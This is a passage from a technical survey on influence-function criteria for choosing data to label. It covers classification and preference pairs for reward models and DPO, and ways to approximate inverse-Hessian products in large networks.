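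**Fisher information and expected gradient length.** Squared influence is closely related to some older criteria. The Fisher information of a candidate is the average, over the model's label probabilities, of its gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

$$F(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\ell(x,y)\,\nabla\ell(x,y)^\top .$$

Since the average gradient is zero, $F(x)$ is also the covariance matrix of the gradient. The average squared influence is $s^\top F(x)\,s$, the Fisher information in the single direction that matters to the reference loss. The sum of the diagonal of $F(x)$ is the average squared length of the gradient, which counts every direction equally. Expected gradient length is nearly the same, but averages the lengths without squaring them. For two classes it equals $2p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$, so a candidate with unusually large features scores high even if those features don't affect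 the reference set, which makes the method prone to choosing outliers.

Fisher information can also replace the reference loss when the reference labels are missing. Xu and Kazantsev tried choosing examples that would reduce either the total Fisher information of an unlabelled pool or the entropy of the model's predictions on it. The two goals are similar in logistic regression, because a model lowers both by making more confident predictions. Neither worked well. Even when the scores used the candidates' true labels and the method achieved its goal, test accuracy was the lowest of the strategies compared, so confidence alone is evidently a poor substitute for a low loss on labelled examples.

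**Gradient-norm bounds.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Active Learning via Improving Test Performance*, avoid the reference set altogether. The size of an influence score can't exceed the product of two lengths:

$$|\mathcal I(x,y)|\le\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x,y)\rVert .$$

The first length is the same for every candidate, so they rank the pool by the second. They reason that removing an example with a large gradient from the training set raises the upper bound on the test loss, so such examples are worth having. But a higher bound doesn't imply a higher loss, and an example with a large gradient could do a lot of harm as well as a lot of good. They rely on the observation that removing a training example usually does more harm than good over a whole test set.

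Wang and colleagues offer two ways to handle the missing label. One takes the gradient of the expected loss over the model's label probabilities, and the other takes the gradient of the entropy of those probabilities. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, these are the same formula, because the expected value of $-\log p$ is the entropy. The gradient can be nonzero only because the probabilities used as weights also depend on the parameters. Holding those weights fixed in the code would make it zero, since the gradient of the loss averages to zero under the model's own probabilities.

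In the two-class case the length of this gradient is

$$p(1-p)\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|\lVert x\rVert .$$

This is zero at $p=0.5$ and largest at about $p=0.82$ or $0.18$, so the method skips the most uncertain candidates even though it uses entropy. It also contains the factor $\lVert x\rVert$, so Wang and colleagues' criticism that expected gradient length selects outliers seems to apply to their own score too.

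Wang and colleagues do report evidence that the bound is useful. On CIFAR-10, at least 2,290 of the 2,500 images selected by the bound were also selected by the full influence formula, which used the true labels and the test data for this comparison. The label-free gradient is a weaker guide to the true one in early rounds. In the first round, 703 of the 2,500 images selected were among the 2,500 with the largest true gradients, compared with about 250 expected by chance. By the last round, the figure was 2,448. Wang and colleagues also argue that ignoring the gradient's direction produces more varied batches, since similar images with the same label have gradients that point the same way. This is only partly convincing, because near-duplicates also have gradients of nearly the same length.

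**The regularity tangent.** Eaton proposes another score that needs no reference set. Suppose training minimizes the average loss plus $\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$, where $\Omega$ is a penalty on large parameters and $\lambda$ sets its strength. By the same argument that gave the influence function, the fitted parameters change with $\lambda$ at the rate

$$t=\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\lambda}=-H^{-1}\nabla\Omega(\hat\theta).$$

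Eaton calls this vector the regularity tangent. The score is the average of $\big(t^\top\nabla\ell(x,y)\big)^2$ over the possible labels, weighted by the model's probability for each. It is highest for candidates whose loss would change most if the model fitted its existing data slightly more or less closely. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the same score measures how strongly adding the candidate would change the penalty term, which Eaton treats as a measure of the model's complexity. The vector takes as much memory as the parameters and can be computed alongside them during training.

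At the end of training, the gradients of the average training loss and the penalty must cancel. The regularity tangent is therefore proportional to the vector $s$ that one would get by using the training set as the reference set, and the score is squared influence on the training loss. It also ignores the direction of influence, and it can't favour candidates that matter to a particular hospital or scanner. Eaton illustrates the score with plots for a polynomial fitted to six points and leaves any test of using it to choose examples for labelling to later work.

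### Label probabilities from a separate model

Squaring a score removes its direction. To keep the direction, a method needs a value of $r$ that reflects where the model is wrong, and Xu and Kazantsev list a separately estimated model as one possible source. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method called GOIMDA. Its surrogate labeller is an ensemble of neural networks, whose averaged predictions supply the label probabilities for scoring. Each network has a different random starting point and trains on a different subset of the labelled data, made by leaving some examples out (the jackknife).

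Yao and colleagues show that the expected influence under the true label probabilities is a product of two factors. With the sign used here, it is

$$\bar{\mathcal I}(x)=-\underbrace{q^\top H^{-1}\nabla\eta(x)}_{\text{goal alignment}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\big(\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[y\mid x]-\mathbb E_{\text{true}}[y\mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction bias}},$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the model's raw output before its conversion to a probability. In logistic regression $\nabla\eta(x)$ is just $x$, so the goal alignment is $a$ and the prediction bias is $p$ minus the true probability. This is the earlier formula, $(r-p)\,a$, with $r$ equal to the truth.

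Goal alignment is how the reference loss would change if the model's output for this candidate changed. Prediction bias is how far, and in which direction, the output needs to change. A candidate is worth labelling only if the model is wrong about it and correcting the error would help on the reference set. Suppose the model gives the smudged digit an 80% chance of being a 7, but the ensemble gives it 30%. The score is $(0.3-0.8)\times5=-2.5$, so the digit looks well worth labelling. If the ensemble gave 95%, the score would be $+0.75$, and the digit would look slightly harmful.

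If the ensemble agreed with the model at 80%, the score would be zero again, because their disagreement is the only information about which way the label is likely to push the model. This is also how GOIMDA differs from uncertainty sampling. Some digits are so smudged that half of annotators would read a 7 and half a 1. A model that gives each reading a probability of one half is already right, so its prediction bias is zero and the expected benefit of labeling the digit is zero to first order, but uncertainty sampling would put that digit at the top of the list.

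GOIMDA also uses the ensemble to supply labels for reference inputs that have none. As before, the model's own probabilities would not work, because they would make the average gradient of the reference loss zero, and every candidate would then score zero whatever its label.

To test how much the prediction bias matters, Yao and colleagues simulated data with 20 features generated from three underlying factors, and generated labels from a logistic model whose parameters they knew. Each run started with one labelled example of each class and a pool of nearly 50,000 candidates. They refitted a logistic regression after every new label and averaged the test accuracy over 200 runs. Scoring with the true parameter error, which is unknown in practice, reached high accuracy with the fewest labels. Scoring with the jackknife estimate did nearly as well. A version meant to contain no information about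 bias was consistently worse than both, but still better than random choice.

The close match between the jackknife and the truth is good evidence that a method can estimate the bias from the labelled data alone, at least when the model has the right form. The comparison with the version meant to ignore bias is harder to interpret. To approximate the bias, Yao and colleagues multiply the candidate's features by the difference between the fitted and true parameters. For this version, they replaced that difference with a vector of ones. They describe the result as equivalent to choosing the candidate that most reduces uncertainty about the parameters, which in logistic regression is the one with the highest leverage. But a vector of ones assumes that every parameter is too large by the same amount. The score still includes goal alignment and is now multiplied by the sum of the candidate's features,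 so it isn't a pure leverage rule. The experiment shows that a good estimate of the bias works better than an arbitrary one, but it doesn't directly test whether GOIMDA beats a rule that makes no assumption about bias.

A surrogate labeller also has limits that don't show up in a well-specified simulation. The ensemble learns from the same labelled examples as the model. If those examples contain no images from the hospital's new scanner, all the networks may misread its images in the same way and so agree with the model where a label would be most useful. Elsewhere, some of the disagreement will come from random differences between training runs rather than real errors. The method also takes more computation, since the ensemble needs retraining as new labels arrive. Yao and colleagues used ten networks for handwritten digits and film reviews, and five for handwritten letters.

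A method can avoid label probabilities by predicting the influence score directly. One such method computes influence scores for the labelled examples, trains a regression model to predict them, and applies the model to the unlabelled pool. In Xiao and Liu's comparison, it beat random choice on four of the nine datasets, the same number as the pseudo-label.

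## Scoring an unlabelled preference pair

A preference pair has two possible labels, so the algebra for the smudged digit applies almost unchanged. The main difference is that a reward model learns only from the contrast between the two responses.

### The two possible gradients

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ is the difference in predicted rewards. Let

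$$d=\nabla r(x,y_1)-\nabla r(x,y_2)$$

be the difference between the gradients of the two rewards. A small step of the parameters along $d$ raises the first response's reward relative to the second's.

If the annotator prefers $y_1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-p)$. If the annotator prefers $y_2$, the loss is $-\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, and the slope is $p$. By the chain rule, the two possible loss gradients are

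$$-(1-p)\,d\qquad\text{and}\qquad p\,d.$$

The gradients for the two possible labels point in opposite directions and average to zero under the model's own probabilities, as in any model trained by maximum likelihood. With $s=H^{-1}q$ as before and $a=s^\top d=q^\top H^{-1}d$, the two influence scores are $(1-p)a$ and $-pa$. The expected squared influence under the same probabilities is $p(1-p)\,a^2$.

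This is the digit's formula with $d$ in place of the pixels. The match is exact when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it is in the last layer of most reward models. Then $d$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) points out that fitting the reward model is logistic regression on those differences. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of $d$ and turns $p$ into $1-p$, which leaves the squared influence unchanged.

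Anything the two responses share cancels in $d$, so a parameter that raises every reward for a prompt by the same amount has no effect on the loss. $H$ therefore has no inverse unless training includes a penalty on large parameters or the calculation adds damping.

The same cancellation causes a problem for uncertainty sampling. If two responses differ only by a comma, $p$ is close to one half, so uncertainty sampling ranks the pair at the top. But $d$ is close to zero, so the label would teach the model almost nothing. Shen and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about how good either of them is. The pairs worth comparing have different features but similar predicted rewards.

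### Reducing uncertainty about all the parameters

The Fisher information of a pair is $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$. For a linear reward, adding this up over the $n$ labelled pairs gives $nH$. If the model is correct and $n$ is large, the fitted parameters scatter around the true ones with covariance $(nH)^{-1}$, so the plausible values form an ellipsoid. D-optimal design chooses data to maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of this ellipsoid. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

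$$1+\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)\,d^\top H^{-1}d.$$

The best single addition is therefore the pair with the highest information score, $p(1-p)\,d^\top H^{-1}d$. Divided by $n$, this score is the pair's leverage, so D-optimal design selects the pairs whose effect the influence formula overstates most. The existing labels barely constrain the parameters along such a pair's $d$, which makes its label informative but also makes the pair's own curvature too large to ignore.

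A second copy of a pair increases the determinant by a smaller factor than the first, so the method has some protection against near-duplicates. Influence scores lack this protection because they add up over a batch. Shen and colleagues distinguish a version that scores the new batch alone from a "past-aware" version that also includes information from earlier labels. Scoring the new batch alone can lead to spending money on directions that earlier labels have already settled.

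*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose annotators as well as pairs. A common model of annotators, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, multiplies the reward difference by a reliability $\kappa$, so that $p=\sigma(\kappa\Delta)$. The pair's information is then $\kappa^2p(1-p)\,dd^\top$. If two responses have equal rewards, an annotator with twice the reliability gives four times the information. But if the rewards differ by 2, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 2 reduces the factor $\kappa^2p(1-p)$ from 0.105 to 0.071. The more reliable annotator's answer is almost certain in advance, while the less reliable annotator sometimes prefers the lower-reward response, which helps to show how large the difference is. Under this model, the most reliable annotators should therefore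 label the pairs with the smallest reward differences.

The information score needs no reference set because it treats uncertainty about every parameter as equally worth removing. Shen and colleagues count this in favour of D-optimal design, since a rival criterion, G-optimality, requires someone to say which predictions matter. A reference set answers that question. Squared influence also has an interpretation in terms of uncertainty. To first order, uncertainty about the parameters makes the reference loss uncertain, with variance $q^\top(nH)^{-1}q$. If $h$ is the pair's leverage, adding the pair reduces this variance by

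$$\frac{p(1-p)\,a^2}{n^2(1+h)}.$$

When leverages are small, ranking by squared influence is therefore the same as ranking by how much each label would reduce uncertainty about the reference loss. This justifies the ranking better than the potential to disrupt predictions does, although reducing uncertainty about a loss is not the same as reducing the loss.

MacKay pointed out in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) that different choices of what to gain information about lead to different selection rules. These rules all assume that the model has the right form, which the abstract suggests may be "their main weakness". If the features used to model preferences leave out something annotators care about, such as whether a joke is funny, more labels would make the model more certain but would not correct the omission.

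### Two pairs, different rankings

Suppose a reward model has only two parameters, the weights on length and politeness. The length weight is zero, and the politeness weight is large and positive. The Hessian is $H=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, so the existing labels constrain the length weight four times as tightly as the politeness weight. The gradient of the reference loss is $q=(1,1)$, so both weights are too high for the reference pairs.

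In pair A, the first response is longer but equally polite, so $d=(2,0)$ and $p=0.5$. In pair B, the first response is more polite but the same length, so $d=(0,1)$ and $p=0.9$. The shared vector is $s=H^{-1}q=(0.25,1)$, which gives $a=0.5$ for A and $a=1$ for B.

| Rule | Pair A | Pair B | Pair favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | A |
| Information score, $p(1-p)\,d^\top H^{-1}d$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | A |
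| Squared influence, $p(1-p)\,a^2$ | 0.0625 | 0.09 | B |
| Influence score with a pseudo-label | +0.25 or −0.25 | +0.1 | depends on the tie |

The information score agrees with uncertainty here because $d^\top H^{-1}d$ is 1 for both pairs. The contrast in A is twice as large, but it lies in a direction with four times the curvature. Squared influence favours B because the politeness weight accounts for 80% of the uncertainty about the reference loss, and a label for A gives no information about that weight.

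The pseudo-label for B marks the polite response as preferred. Training on that label would push the politeness weight even higher, so B gets a score of +0.1, and a method that labels only pairs with negative scores would skip it. Labelling B would be valuable in the unlikely case that the annotator preferred the less polite response, which would give a score of −0.9. The model assigns equal probability to both labels for A, so A's score is +0.25 or −0.25 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

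A surrogate labeller could restore the direction. If an ensemble of reward models estimated the probability for B at 0.6, the expected influence would be $(0.6-0.9)\times1=-0.3$, and B would look worth labelling for the right reason. As with the digit, this works only if the model is actually wrong where the ensemble disagrees with it.

The result also depends on the Hessian. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix, a common shortcut in large networks, changes the squared influence to 1 for A and 0.09 for B and reverses the ranking. This shortcut leaves out how the existing labels already constrain the length weight.

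Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, would object to labelling B. They argue that the usual design criteria depend only on the width of the confidence interval for each reward difference, not on its location. With 25 labelled pairs, the standard error of the reward difference is 0.2 for both A and B. The 95% interval for B runs from about 1.8 to 2.6, so the model can already predict which response people prefer. The interval for A runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so either response could be the preferred one. Zhao and Jun therefore divide each pair's standard error by the size of its reward difference, and choose which pairs to label so as to minimize the largest ratio.

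This is the right approach if the only goal is to predict the winner of every pair. The reference loss also depends on how confident the predictions are, and a label for B could improve the predictions for many other pairs that differ in politeness. Zhao and Jun's full criterion accounts for these indirect benefits, but simply labelling near-ties does not. Their theory also assumes that no pair is exactly tied. If people are split evenly over A, the interval will keep including zero no matter how many labels one collects.

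### Using DPO's implicit reward

DPO's implicit reward compares the language model with a fixed reference model, which contributes nothing to the gradient, so

$$d=\beta\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

The formulas for squared influence and the information score stay the same, with $H$ and $q$ now computed from the DPO loss. The parameters are those of the language model itself.

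The reference model still affects $p$. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, DPO's predictions compare the ratios of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Suppose training has lowered the probability of one short response from 0.04 to 0.02 and raised that of another from 0.001 to 0.002. The model is still ten times as likely to write the first, but its implicit reward favours the second. With $\beta=0.1$, $p$ is 0.47 for the first response, so judging uncertainty from the raw probabilities would give the wrong answer.

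When training starts from the reference model, every implicit reward is zero and $p$ is one half for every pair. Uncertainty sampling then can't rank the pool, so the first batch depends entirely on $d$. Even later, $p$ can change slowly. With $\beta=0.1$, reaching $p=0.9$ requires one response's probability ratio to be about 3.5 billion times the other's. Long responses can reach this because their probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens, but $p$ will stay close to one half for many pairs.

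*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses an untargeted score that leaves out $p(1-p)$. It chooses the pair with the largest value of $\sqrt{d^\top V^{-1}d}$, where $V$ is the sum of $dd^\top$ over the pairs already selected. Since $V$ doesn't depend on the labels, it can be updated after each choice within a batch, before any annotator has answered. This makes the next choice less likely to be a near-copy of a pair already selected. However, a pair whose outcome is almost certain can score as highly as one whose outcome is close to even. If we used the example's $H$ in place of $V$, A and B would tie.

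Response length can also distort the score. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that longer texts have smaller gradients, which would make the method prefer short responses, so they rescale every gradient to norm 1. This removes the bias but also removes real differences in how strongly pairs would affect the model, so the rescaled score measures novelty and no longer estimates the effect of adding the pair.

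For a pair that already has a label, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write out the influence under DPO. With $H$ replaced by the identity and the sign used here, it is

$$-\beta\,(1-p_w)\;v^\top\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $p_w$ is the model's probability for the choice the annotator made. The vector $v=-q$ is the direction in which the reference pairs would move the parameters, with most weight on the pairs that the model predicts worst. A pair helps if learning its label moves the parameters in a similar direction. This makes the composition of the reference set matter a great deal.

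### What the reference set should contain

A reference set for image classification mainly has to come from the right hospital or scanner, but one for preferences also has to come from the right people. Liu and colleagues describe the central statistical challenge when annotators differ as deciding whether a reward model should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's, or some compromise. Influence functions can't be used to decide this, because they are computed with whatever the reference labels favour as the goal.

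Suppose a share $v_1$ of annotators prefers the first response in a reference pair. The gradient of that pair's loss, averaged over the annotators, is $(p-v_1)d$. If 60% prefer the first response and the model predicts 60%, the pair correctly contributes nothing to $q$. If the reference set keeps only the majority label, $v_1$ becomes 1 and the contribution is $-0.4d$. The scores then favour candidates that would make the model more certain than the annotators are. It is therefore better to collect several votes on each reference pair and keep them all.

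Keeping the votes doesn't help when two groups want opposite things. If, in the example of pairs A and B, one group's reference gradient is $(1,1)$ and the other's is $(1,-1)$, the first group wants less weight on politeness and the second wants more. The average gradient is $(1,0)$, which gives B a squared influence of zero, although its score is 0.09 for each group separately. A method that averages the gradients would never select a pair for a label about politeness, the one question on which the groups disagree. Computing a separate vector $s$ for each group and averaging the squared scores restores B's score of 0.09. This takes one inverse-Hessian-vector product per group, which is practical for a few groups but not for thousands of individuals. Even then, the scores can only identify the pairs that matter to the groups, because a single reward model can't satisfy both.

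A reference set can also target a particular fault. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) built one set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was both helpful and short, and another of 171 pairs in which it was helpful and free of flattery. They used the sets to look for biased labels in existing data, but the same sets could guide which new pairs to label. A set in which the shorter response is always preferred could teach the model to be brief even when a question needs a long answer. A set meant to correct a preference for length should therefore include some pairs in which the longer response is better.

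The responses in the reference set matter as well as their labels. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to its own training prompts and to responses from the current policy, the language model being trained. A reference set of responses from other models may therefore measure the reward model's performance on the wrong responses. The best reference pairs are pairs of fresh responses from the current policy, but these go out of date as the policy changes, and replacing them uses part of the labelling budget.

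### Why a lower preference loss may not improve the policy

Even a perfect estimate of the reference loss would leave a gap, because people use the language model and not the reward model.

Reinforcement learning optimizes for high predicted reward, so it tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still be badly wrong about these responses. The reference set may contain few of them because the earlier policy rarely generated them.

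Razin and colleagues identify a different problem, which can occur even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. If the model gives nearly equal rewards to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero and training is slow. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V_r^{-1/3}$, where $V_r$ is the variance of the reward over the policy's responses, so cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. In a simplified setting, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model that trains a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Since the variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

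Their argument applies mainly to accuracy. The preference loss is a somewhat better guide because, unlike accuracy, it penalizes a correct prediction when the reward difference is tiny. But it does so only for the responses in the reference set, which is another reason to draw those responses from the current policy.

DPO avoids the separate reward model. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage because a better reward model doesn't guarantee that the reinforcement learning step will make use of it. But the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other responses that nobody has compared.

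One remedy is to change the goal, since the vector $q$ can be the gradient of any differentiable quantity. For optimization problems, Yao and colleagues choose the true value of the design that the model recommends. The corresponding goal for preferences would be the true quality of the response that the policy chooses. Nobody can observe that quality directly, so the estimate would again depend on a surrogate.

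Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion for DPO that avoids reference labels. They measure a policy by its expected true reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They prove that the gap between the best policy and the one DPO learns from $n$ comparisons is, up to constants, bounded both above and below by

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I_\pi\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

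Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $dd^\top$ over the pairs sent for labelling, and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its inverse in the directions that comparisons can reveal. An error in a parameter matters only if it changes what the model writes, so the matrix $I_\pi$ measures how much the policy's response probabilities change with the parameters.

To first order, the benefit of adding a pair under this criterion is the average of its squared influence on the log-probabilities of the policy's own responses, without the factor $p(1-p)$ and with $\Sigma$ in place of $H$. Squaring before averaging keeps opposing effects from cancelling, as they can in a single averaged reference gradient. The criterion makes the strong assumptions that the policy family contains the best policy and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The ideal selection also depends on the best policy's parameters, which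 are not known in advance. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead, and their guarantee for this holds only if the two sets of parameters are close.

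## Computing influence scores for large networks

The scores for pairs A and B took a few lines of arithmetic because $H$ had only two rows. Min and colleagues' reward model is built on Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, so its Hessian has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 256 million terabytes. Inverting a matrix with $p$ rows takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, so inverting this Hessian would take about 16,000 years at $10^{18}$ operations per second.

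The Hessian can be very large even when only a small share of a network's parameters are trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the network's weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters this way, and storing the Hessian for just those parameters would require 7,000 terabytes.

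The influence score needs only the shared vector $s=H^{-1}q$. The methods below either find $s$ without forming $H$ or replace $H$ with a matrix that is easier to invert. Neither approach uses a candidate's label, which affects the score only through that candidate's gradient.

### Solving for one vector

$H$ doesn't fit in memory, but its product with a vector does. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector. Koh and Liang point out that automatic differentiation can compute it for one example in about the time an ordinary gradient takes.

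Conjugate gradients uses these products to minimize $\tfrac12 s^\top Hs-q^\top s$, which is lowest where $Hs=q$. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step normally requires a pass through the whole training set. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, instead draw 20 training pairs at each step. This takes less computation, but conjugate gradients relies on the matrix staying the same from step to step, so the error may no longer shrink steadily. They also solve separately for each of 100 reference pairs and average the scores, which takes 100 times as much computation as solving once with the averaged gradient.

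LiSSA, short for linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm, builds up the answer by repeated correction:

$$r_j=q+(I-\alpha H_j)\,r_{j-1},\qquad r_0=q.$$

Here $H_j$ is the Hessian on a small random batch, and $\alpha$ keeps the steps small enough to converge. After many steps, $\alpha r_j$ approximates $H^{-1}q$. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5, $\alpha=1$ and $q=1$, the recursion produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but the recursion has only reached 64 after 100 steps. Stopping early therefore underestimates influence in flat directions, where a new label moves the parameters most. The random batches also add noise. Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each. Yao and colleagues tried both solvers for active learning and found no significant difference in how well the selected examples worked.

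Both solvers can break down if the loss curves downwards in some direction. Yao and colleagues describe a version of conjugate gradients that avoids this by working with $H^2+\lambda I$, but it still returns a shift with the wrong sign in that direction.

### Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoid negative curvature by replacing $H$ with $G+\lambda I$. The constant $\lambda$ is the damping, and $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. For a reward model, the Hessian of one pair's loss is

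$$p(1-p)\,dd^\top+(p-b)\,\nabla^2\Delta,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Gauss–Newton keeps the first term, which is the pair's Fisher information, and drops the second. The dropped term matters most where the model predicts a pair badly and the reward is strongly nonlinear in the parameters. What remains doesn't depend on the label, just as in logistic regression.

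When labels are scarce, the choice of $\lambda$ has a large effect. With 1,000 labelled pairs and 42 million parameters, $G$ has curvature in at most 1,000 directions, and $\lambda$ alone sets the scale in all the others. In the example of pairs A and B, with curvatures 4 and 1, squared influence favoured B, but it favours A for any $\lambda$ above 0.29. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias use 0.01, but a suitable value depends on the curvature of the loss.

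Damping also changes what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped formula describes a model that starts from its current parameters and learns the new example under a penalty for moving its parameters or outputs too far. This is closer to a small update than to retraining from scratch.

### Curvature one layer at a time

Consider a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. For a single input vector, the gradient of the layer's weights is the outer product of that vector and the gradient at the outputs. Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, assumes that these two are statistically independent and ignores interactions between layers. The layer's block of $G$ then reduces to an $M\times M$ matrix $C_{\text{in}}$ and a $P\times P$ matrix $C_{\text{out}}$. If $Q$ holds the layer's part of $q$, arranged like the weights, the matching part of $s$ is

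$$C_{\text{out}}^{-1}\,Q\,C_{\text{in}}^{-1}.$$

With 4,096 inputs and outputs, the full block would take about 1,100 terabytes, while the two small matrices take 134 megabytes.

Grosse and colleagues use a corrected version, EK-FAC, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It keeps the eigenvectors of the two small matrices but measures the curvature along each of the $MP$ resulting directions, which removes part of the error from assuming independence. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to each measured curvature. The extra storage is $1+M/P+P/M$ times the size of the layer's weights, or three times for a square layer. They apply EK-FAC only to the network's feed-forward layers, so the scores omit any influence through changes to the attention layers.

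Once EK-FAC is in place, computing $s$ takes little compute, and the candidates' gradients become the bottleneck. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. One of their remedies is to keep only the 10,000 texts that share the most distinctive words with the query, which can miss texts related only in meaning. They also compress the queries' vectors so that hundreds fit in memory and can use the same candidate gradient. This would suit a reference set with several groups of annotators, each with its own vector.

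### Gradients of low-rank adapters

*DataInf* (2023) presents a shortcut for models trained with LoRA. It approximates the curvature by outer products of the labelled examples' gradients, $g_ig_i^\top$. For a single example, $g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I$ has a simple inverse, and the method averages these inverses instead of inverting the average:

$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right).$$

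DataInf needs only dot products between gradients and no iterations. But each term in its average shrinks a vector along just one direction, and averaging divides that shrinkage by $n$, the number of labelled examples. If 1,000 labelled examples have gradients at right angles to each other, no direction shrinks by more than 0.1%, however steep the loss is. DataInf then ranks candidates almost as if $H$ were the identity. It makes a substantial correction only where many labelled examples have gradients along the same line. Min and colleagues give a worst-case error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer, and note that computing the actual error is infeasible for a large language model.

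This shortcut isn't necessary when there are few labels. The algebra that inverts the matrix for one example extends to $n$ examples and requires inverting only an $n\times n$ matrix. For 1,000 labelled pairs, that matrix takes 4 megabytes of storage. The gradients used to compute its entries are harder to store, and would take 156 gigabytes for Min and colleagues' reward model.

### Compressing gradients

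Compressing the gradients removes most of that obstacle. These influence calculations use gradients only through their dot products, which a random projection can roughly preserve while shortening the vectors. Min and colleagues shuffle a gradient's 42 million entries, flip their signs at random, divide them into 65,536 bins and add up each bin, using the same shuffle and sign flips for every gradient. This shrinks each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, and the gradients of 100,000 pairs from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes.

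The typical error in a dot product is about $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 1/256, of the product of the two vectors' lengths. This error is negligible for gradients that point in nearly the same direction, but it is about 40% of the true value when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.01.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) describes two other methods that also project gradients, TRAK and LoGra. TRAK uses a random projection. LoGra attaches small extra layers to the network to shrink both dimensions of each layer's gradient matrix, which keeps memory use low.

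Projection also makes a curvature matrix small enough to write out in full, at 67 megabytes for 4,096 dimensions. This is useful for the information score, $d^\top H^{-1}d$, which has no shared vector $s$ and would otherwise need a separate solve for every pair. However, the projection mixes flat directions with steep ones, so inverting the smaller matrix adds its own error.

### Leaving out the Hessian

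TracIn avoids $H$ by following the steps of training. One gradient step on an example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the reference loss by about $-\eta\,q^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, give the full score as a sum over saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$. With the sign used here, it is

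$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,q_t^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t).$$

Leaving out $H$ is the shortcut that reversed the ranking of A and B.

TracIn can also give misleading scores to unlabelled candidates. Suppose an algorithm averages over the possible labels using the final model's probabilities. The average is zero at the final checkpoint, but earlier checkpoints predicted different probabilities, so for a preference pair the total is

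$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,(p_T-p_t)\,q_t^\top d_t.$$

This can rank the pool, but it reflects only what the model has learned about the pair from other labels, not what the pair's own label would add.

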